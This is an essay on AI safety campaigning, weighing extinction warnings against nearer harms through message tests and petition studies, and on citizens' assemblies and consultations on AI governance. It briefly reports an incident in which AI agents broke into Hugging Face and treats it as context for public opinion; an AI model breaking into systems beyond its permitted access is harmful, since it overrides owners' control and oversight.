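After the rallies of 14 November and Anthropic's stock market listing, protesters gathered outside the company's offices in San Francisco. Africanews' *US* (2026) describes their demands for strict regulation and human control. In the first week of December a new group, Irreplaceable, launched a campaign costing at least $1 million and modelled on the nuclear freeze. It aims to halt all development of the most advanced AI. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. He expects more Republicans to support slowing down as voters contact their representatives. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, is also more hopeful than she was a year ago, because the public is more engaged and several states have passed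 laws. Both advocate the changes they predict, and by early December Congress had not passed any of the bills on catastrophic risk.

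## Extinction or nearer harms: which message draws people into the AI debate?

People who want the public to press for AI safety rules disagree about which message to use. Some campaigners talk about human extinction from the start. Others would begin with harms to jobs and children, expecting the resulting public pressure to produce rules that also guard against catastrophe.

### The two strategies

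One argument for talking about extinction is that only a danger on that scale justifies the halt or pause that ControlAI and PauseAI ask for. A government could respond to the loss of some office jobs with retraining or benefits, so on this view a campaign about jobs would win people over to the wrong policies. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* adds that comparing AI with other major threats may stop people from assuming that the warning is only about problems such as unemployment.

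Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that nearer harms are the better message for drawing people into the debate. They point out that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. They expect public anger about such harms to lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They cite the precedent of environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one lasting agenda.

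*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, adds a British precedent. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than his original complaint. The founder accepts that warnings of extinction can persuade legislators, as ControlAI's did, and objects only to using them to build mass pressure. Campaigners could therefore warn legislators about extinction while talking to the public about nearer harms.

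### The Seismic Foundation's test

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages picked at random.

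A simple way to score a message is to count the times people chose it as best, subtract the times they chose it as worst, and divide by the times they saw it. Suppose people see a message 400 times, and choose it as best 160 times and as worst 60 times. Its score is (160 − 60) / 400, or +0.25. If all the messages were equally good, people would choose it as best about 100 times and as worst about 100 times, so its score would be about zero.

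Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people don't reject every message about a large disaster.

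These scores measure relative appeal. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are overall. A message can therefore come top without moving anyone to act. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't record whether anyone did. Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

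Three messages are a small sample of a theme. Mental health did badly mostly because of one message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme would have scored about zero. A better warning about extinction might also have scored higher, though a message's theme generally mattered more than its style. The researchers have no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, since they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but the result does suit the strategy they recommend.

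The test also took place nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the incident made warnings of catastrophe more believable. In dial tests, focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. In late July, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious described the Hugging Face attack instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering. Engagious gives no figures and changed other parts of the script, so the size of the effect is unknown.

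The Seismic test didn't examine whether concern about jobs leads people to support rules on catastrophic risk, which is its most important gap. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the pressure could lead only to age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. The November 2026 votes on data centres give some support to that worry, because they did little to limit AI itself.

People may support moderate safety rules without much persuasion from either message. In the Engagious groups, people supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support between 59% and 78%. The choice of message probably matters more for a ban, which would require greater sacrifices and divides people more.

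### Why extinction might fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI.

One suggested reason people resist warnings about extinction is that they avoid thinking about their own death and push away messages that remind them of it. This may be true of some people, but it doesn't explain why Americans in Friedman's survey put cancer and heart disease at the top of their spending priorities. In research by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. The most common objection was simply that other priorities mattered more.

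Their second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, which few people would guess. This could make a forecast of runaway AI progress feel unrealistic. But someone may also reject the forecast without making a mathematical mistake, because they doubt that the doubling will continue. The bias also can't explain why many voters think extinction is likely and still rank AI low as an issue.

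The third explanation is that people struggle to engage with a danger they can't relate to their own lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on two subjects other than AI risk. They used AI to help people write a story about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made the danger feel closer by a modest 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for related policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

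Personal relevance therefore helps, but it doesn't reliably change what people want done. In the experiment, a satellite attack came to feel close to participants, even though most had never lived through one. This suggests that campaigners who want to talk about extinction might be able to make a loss of control over AI feel close too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

These explanations do not easily account for *The Day After*, a film about mass death that drew a vast audience. Trippenbach and colleagues reply in a footnote that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is more convincing for Europe than for the United States, where most people were too young to remember the war and the mainland had not been bombed. The film also changed opinion less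 than people expected, so it may not need explaining. The nuclear freeze movement is harder to explain, because it drew huge crowds with a message about annihilation.

### What people learn from articles and videos

In the Existential Risk Observatory's studies, people who heard about extinction from AI became more worried about it. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Alexia Georgiadis recruited ten groups of 50 people in December 2022 and showed each group an article or a video. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. When asked to list three possible causes of extinction, about 40% of participants mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before.

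A second study, *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. Items from outlets that participants trusted generally did better, but each outlet carried a different story, so trust may not be the reason.

These results suggest that blunt warnings don't automatically backfire. But the participants had agreed to read or watch the item, whereas people at home can ignore it. The studies had no comparison group, and participants who answer the same question twice within minutes can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. The studies also didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

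People who choose to attend an event can change their views even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a book talk at Harvard where the audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, though few members of the general public would start at 50%.

In the Observatory's repeated surveys, the share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% later in 2026, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The group thinks the summer's incidents may have contributed. If so, those incidents raised awareness more in less than a year than campaigners had in the previous two.

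### Petitions and donations

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closest to testing the two strategies directly in a randomised trial in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing it made people to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay doesn't break down the signatures by harm, so it's unclear whether reading about extinction led to fewer of them.

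Extinction came last in both this trial and the Seismic test. The two used different methods in different countries, so a fluke is unlikely. The result for jobs is less certain. Jobs came first in the Seismic test, but that test had no environmental messages, and environmental damage clearly beat jobs in the British trial. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Social Change Lab had already called anger essential to a movement, in Waging Nonviolence (2025), so the finding matches what it expected.

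The essay also compares PauseAI's London march of about 300 people with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is poor because marching takes far more effort than signing.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason not to treat a message's appeal as a measure of whether people will act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions, including one on nuclear disarmament. In the second, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points and the share who gave their earnings to the petition's sponsor by 6.1 points.

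Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight methods of persuasion and found that those that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective way to get them to sign. Eight methods are too few to rule out a moderate link between changing opinions and winning signatures, and the study did not compare messages about different harms.

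They also found that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but produced signatures mainly among people who already supported it. A campaign that needs a few thousand letters to Congress might therefore do well to talk about extinction to people who already fear it, even if the message doesn't persuade most others. The Seismic test ranked messages for the general public, so it can't show which ones would get that smaller group to write.

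### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some people who work on present harms object to talk of extinction for a different reason. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments testing the objection that warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about nearer harms. Of the 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and a control group read none. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses,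 which people considered more likely than catastrophe throughout.

In one experiment, ratings of the impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The fall was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and a larger follow-up found no fall. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to sign a petition, but their article doesn't report the result.

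People can worry about extinction and nearer harms at the same time more easily than a legislature can pass laws on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown. The first AI measures to advance in Congress after the midterms, on electricity bills and chip exports, fit that finding.

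### Honesty about the main concern

A campaign that leads with jobs may be honest about its concerns. Present harms are a central concern for the AI Now Institute, which wants AI to matter to people because it affects their "material lives". Other campaigners may care about both present harms and extinction, and see a connection between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could make other existential risks worse.

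Organisers who mainly fear extinction but campaign on another subject because it tests better can end up using people's support for something those people never agreed to. Parents who sign a petition about chatbots and get mandatory safety testing have received something they wanted, even if the organisers had a further reason to want it. But they have not agreed to an international halt to AI development, and the organisers would be misusing their signatures to help justify one. Campaigners who complain that companies impose risks on people without asking them have a particular reason not to do this.

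Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy openly, and want campaigners to deliberately link everyday harms to wider rules. They also propose using the availability heuristic, saying that vivid stories of harm can raise AI's importance "regardless of how common they may be". This is a separate problem, because a campaign can be open about its aims and still leave parents with an exaggerated idea of how often chatbots contribute to a child's death.

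The extinction warning "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" states as a certainty something on which experts disagree widely. In a discussion of the Observatory's first study, one reader didn't want to measure success by how many people had a new nightmare. Someone from the Observatory replied that people have a right to know, and that campaigners shouldn't decide for others what is good for them to know. This is a strong argument for telling people about the risk at some point, but not necessarily for opening a campaign with it.

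Engagious tested a script that began with jobs, data centres and children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and then to catastrophe, and only then called for regulation. This order keeps most of the practical advantage, and listeners knew about the larger fear before they gave their opinion. A petition could do the same by stating its organisers' main worry and the exact rules they want above the signature line. It would probably lose some signatures, but nobody has measured how many.

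## Public consultations and citizens' assemblies on AI

Governments and AI companies mostly seek the public's views on AI through open calls for comment, citizens' assemblies, or exercises that a company runs itself. An open call lets anyone reply, so the organiser mainly chooses how widely to advertise it, how long to leave it open and how technical to make the questions. For an assembly, the organiser also decides how to recruit members, which experts they hear and how many days they have. A company that runs its own exercise makes all these choices and then decides whether the answers will change its product.

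### Open calls for comment

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares calls for comment in three countries. Australia asked about a discussion paper on responsible AI, Colombia about a draft plan for adopting AI ethically, and the United States about AI models that anyone can download and run.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
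| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (74%) |
| What followed | Interim response, January 2024 | Final plan, 12 February 2024 | Report to the White House, July 2024 |

Even Australia received only about one response for every 50,000 residents, and the United States about one per million. None of the governments advertised widely. American officials announced their call in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal, then asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

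Australia made the most effort to consult the public, holding eleven roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Australians may have been keener to comment because a public inquiry was reporting at the time on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments.

Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that the comments changed policy. An American official said his agency had "listened to concerns" without saying what they were. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed and said comments had improved it, but the plan kept the draft's structure and content and didn't identify any changes. When the researchers asked, the ministry replied that its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones.

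The conclusion that none of the three governments was responsive seems harsh on Australia, which answered particular submissions and set up a temporary expert group after people had asked for specialised oversight. The lack of a written record elsewhere also doesn't prove that the comments had no effect. An official can use a good argument without crediting it, though the person who sent it can't tell whether that happened. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a consultation.

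Open consultations are better for finding facts and objections that officials have missed than for measuring public opinion. Respondents choose to take part, and many already follow the subject closely, so officials should not treat their comments as votes. In the American consultation, anonymous respondents strongly favoured open models, but this is weak evidence of what other Americans want.

### How a citizens' assembly works

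Citizens' assemblies reach fewer people than polls, but they give participants time to study competing proposals. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge such proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents an assembly that a Swiss technology university held with the University of Geneva in November 2025.

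The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members from these volunteers by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political views.

Members spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion, such as sharing speaking time fairly. They then deliberated, chose five issues, and wrote and approved 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, labels for work made by people, and help for workers who have to change careers.

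### What a random sample can miss

If a share *p* of the population holds some view, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes nobody who holds it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 150 people, the size of France's 2019–20 climate convention, the chance of missing a view held by 10% of the population is about one in seven million. The chance of missing a view held by 1% is about 22%, and it rises to 67% with 40 people, as in Switzerland. For a global assembly, 1% of the population is about 80 million people.

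Being present doesn't guarantee influence either. A view held by 1% of the public would have one or two supporters among 150 members, and they might be too shy to defend it. An assembly's vote is also an imprecise measure of public opinion. If 150 randomly chosen people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. For 40 people, it is about 15.

These calculations assume that everyone accepts the invitation. In Switzerland, only about 2.5% of those invited were willing and available. They were more likely than the other survey respondents to have a university-level education and less likely to be on the political right. People who placed themselves furthest right made up 11.2% of all respondents but 6.8% of the volunteers. The weighted lottery raised their share to 8.1% and overcorrected for the excess of graduates, but it couldn't correct for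 differences the questionnaire didn't measure.

Suppose that people who deeply distrust the authorities accept an invitation 1% of the time and everyone else accepts 4% of the time. If the distrustful are 10% of the population, they will be only 2.7% of the volunteers. An assembly of 150 would probably include about four of them, instead of the 15 expected if everyone accepted at the same rate. If they are only 1% of the population, the unequal acceptance rates raise the chance that nobody in the assembly shares their view from 22% to more than two-thirds. Paying members and covering childcare can help people who are short of money or time, but may do little for those who think the assembly is a sham.

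This problem is much bigger at an event that anyone can attend. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had chosen to attend a book talk about extinction, and Nate Soares, one of the study's two authors, had also co-written the book.

### What members said about AI risk

Before the Swiss assembly met, 63% of survey respondents were worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% worried about jobs. The five issues that members chose were the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible use. Loss of control was not among them, though the members' general message asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. After four days of discussion, members still gave most of their attention to more immediate problems, much as voters do. The survey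 recorded opinions only before the assembly, so it can't show how far the discussions changed anyone's mind.

A deliberative poll is better suited to measuring how discussion changes people's opinions. Organisers ask a random sample the same questions before and after a discussion, and compare the answers with those of a control group that didn't take part. If both groups' answers change by the same amount, the cause was probably the news and not the discussion. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups. The participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. By the following June the state had repealed and replaced that law, so any advice about it was soon out of date. The poll didn't cover extinction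 or loss of control.

Governments have promised little in response to public consultations and citizens' assemblies on AI. The EPFL AI Center calls its report, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a "compass" for policymakers and the public, and no government had convened the assembly. The European Commission did convene a panel of about 150 people from all 27 EU countries in the autumn of 2026. They met three times to discuss threats to democracy, including AI, and made 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission said these would "inform" its work, which does not commit it to any particular action.

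### What became of the companies' exercises

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of asking the public how AI should behave. Hélène Landemore, whose theory Cremer and Kemp drew on, advised the programme. In August 2026 she wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the programme had never come close to what a company of OpenAI's reach could support.

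Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas this model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles. But Anthropic's new "constitution" for Claude, published in January 2026, was written instead by a small internal team, with help from a few outside experts and from Claude. Anthropic had the means to ask more people. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, though mostly about how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it.

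Meta's exercises lasted longest. In its 2022 exercise, more than 6,300 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Meta held two forums on generative AI in the next two years, each with over 1,000 people. Stanford CDDRL reported that these developed into an industry-wide forum on AI agents, which more companies were due to join in 2026.

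Landemore wants companies to do much more of this, so she has a reason to stress how little they have done. But Kris Rose, who formerly helped run Meta's programme, broadly agrees with her. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) writes that many early efforts across the field were seen as "nice to have" and were easily kept away from the main decisions.

The companies also asked mostly about how their products should behave. Topics at Meta's forums on generative AI included how open chatbots should be with users and how long to keep users' data. A company can easily change how its chatbot behaves, but it might lose its lead if it slowed development. None of these exercises gave the public a say over whether to slow down.

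### A global assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes that the public decide how fast frontier AI advances, through a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. The proposal was made in September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". The proposal develops a more general idea for democratic AI governance that Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) put forward in *Fortune*.

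Landemore and Tang see two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. The international race helps to keep the domestic one going, because American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down. Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter will leave only if they doubt that the others will stay.

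Some invented numbers show why trust matters. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Each country needs good evidence about the other, but neither needs a world government to force it to slow down. Companies may find this harder because there are more of them. If a company is 90% sure that each of five rivals will slow down, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five will.

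The model depends on the value of racing alone, which the table sets at 3. Suppose a lone lead is worth 6 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 50% values the lead at 3, but one that puts it at 10% values it at 5.4, which is more than the 4 it would get if both slowed down. The second government is in a prisoner's dilemma, and no reassurance about its rival would persuade it to slow down.

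Whether the AI race is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the players think AI is, and they disagree. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Each said in September that he wanted to slow down, and both promised to admit outside evaluators. A company risks little by saying this while its rivals are still racing, though letting evaluators in is a more serious step. President Trump's resistance to regulation suggests that he values a lead much more highly than they do. If he does, his administration would first need to be convinced that AI is dangerous.

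Landemore and Tang say that reassurance requires verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". They doubt that evaluators engaged by AI companies, using the companies' own definitions of risk, could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The criticism is fair, but it isn't clear that people chosen by lot could do better. They couldn't detect a hidden training run, so they would depend on technical inspectors, whom Washington and Beijing would have to trust first. During the Cold War the superpowers relied on satellites and on-site inspections for verification.

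*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists, offers a more convincing division of labour. It argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should accept and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but bad at diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and expertise. They would also be too slow to respond to an emergency, but they could set limits in advance on what officials may do in one. On this view, a global assembly could say what pace would be acceptable, and inspectors could check whether companies and countries were keeping to it.

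### Would governments listen?

A global assembly could not compel the United States or China to act, and neither shows much sign of wanting its advice. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that the United States sent working-level officials to the UN's AI dialogue in 2026, where its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. In September the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Washington to discuss pacing with China, but admitted that nobody knew how either government would respond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American delegation, had already sounded discouraging.

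In China, there may be more interest in verifying AI safety commitments than in consulting citizens. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge with contributors from many Chinese technology companies, recommends coordinated checks on whether safety commitments are kept. It mentions the public only as one of several groups that should contribute. Its writers don't speak for the Chinese government, but the report suggests that inspectors would be easier to propose in Beijing than a citizens' assembly.

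The nuclear ban treaty also shows that powerful countries can ignore a norm most others support. An assembly would probably be most useful to a leader who already wanted to slow down and needed to show voters that people in the rival country wanted the same.

### The campaign for a citizens' track

A more modest campaign aims to give citizens a regular place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. About 30 organisations support the Citizens' Track on AI, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and groups from Africa, India and Latin America. Some of these organisations run public deliberations professionally and would gain work if the campaign succeeded.

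The campaign's white paper, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes that communities hold their own assemblies on AI. Their conclusions would feed into global deliberation and then the UN dialogue. This resembles one of several options in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), in which partners hold local dialogues following a common plan and a global report combines the results. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, is now the campaign's interim secretariat.

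Local assemblies are cheaper than flying 150 people to Geneva, and they can include people who would never apply for a visa, but their results are harder to combine. If villages in Uganda and suburbs in Canada discuss different questions, whoever writes the global report has to decide what their answers have in common.

The campaign launched its white paper in July 2026, around the time of the UN meetings in Geneva, and later that month sent recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Scientists have a much more established role than citizens, since the UN already has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report at the dialogue. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly exists and could be a partner, but Patel and Wilson (2025) said in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist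 AI Arms Race?* that it would begin with climate change.

### Who sets the question

Critics say that organisers can determine much of the outcome by choosing the question. NASA limited the questions at its asteroid forums, and an AI company can ask the public how its chatbot should talk without asking whether it should build the next one.

One reply is to let members choose the subject, as the Swiss organisers did, but they may pass over the one that most needs an answer. Anyone who wants to know how much risk of catastrophe people would accept has to ask them directly, and let critics from different sides check the wording and the choice of experts.

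Another response is to make the assembly permanent, so that members can take up subjects that earlier members left out. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for the United Kingdom. A permanent body could also notice if ministers ignored its last report.

### What happens to the advice

Plenty of evidence supports the complaint that governments ignore advice. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. Still, assemblies have sometimes led to major changes. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

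A consultation in Taiwan was more closely related to AI. In March 2024, while Tang was digital minister, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who volunteered discussed online scams, including adverts with AI-generated images of celebrities. In July the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent adverts. The ministry that ran the consultation wanted to act, and hardly anyone defends scams, whereas a limit on the most powerful AI would face much stronger opposition.

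Governments shouldn't have to accept everything an unelected assembly recommends. A reasonable minimum is for them to promise, before the assembly meets, to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date. A similar promise would also have let Colombians see what their ministry had done with their comments.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes going further by tying public advice to federal contracts. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months, then serve for two years and choose three acceptable constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to train models on one of these to win federal contracts that require it. They could refuse, but they would lose valuable business. The council could choose only from documents that companies, researchers and petitioners had submitted, and it wouldn't control how fast companies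 develop AI. Congress or the president would have to agree to set it up.

### AI agents as stand-ins for people

A newer worry is that organisers will ask AI models what the public thinks instead of asking the public. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace real participation. A study of 50 cases by the OECD and a German foundation, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, lists simulation among nine uses of AI in public participation. According to Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), the most common uses are less contentious, such as translating and sorting comments. In Cambridge, an AI tool roughly halved the time officials needed to analyse replies to a consultation.

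In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a method for Google DeepMind in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. This could let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for, including ones that involve confidential information.

In one study, 746 people each helped to divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining the discussion, by sending an agent, and by giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. They were least satisfied with the single model, and sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and joining the discussion.

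The comparison favors agents more than it appears to, because the people who took part discussed the issue with four AI agents and no other humans. The study therefore doesn't show how agents compare with an assembly. Anthis and colleagues also found, using simulated people, that an agent had more influence when it wrote longer messages or was less cooperative, and that agents running on Claude had more influence than those running on the four competing models. Someone who could afford a better agent, or knew how to instruct it, might get more of what they wanted.

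When the simulated people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because they already agreed. Real people would be unlikely to agree so quickly on how to govern systems that had just broken into another company. Landemore, who wants to use chatbots for a first worldwide consultation, acknowledges a related problem, citing an investigation by *The Economist* which found that leading models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She proposes letting people discuss and replace what the models produce, first online and later in national assemblies. Anthis and colleagues likewise recommend using agents to amplify what people say rather than to replace people.
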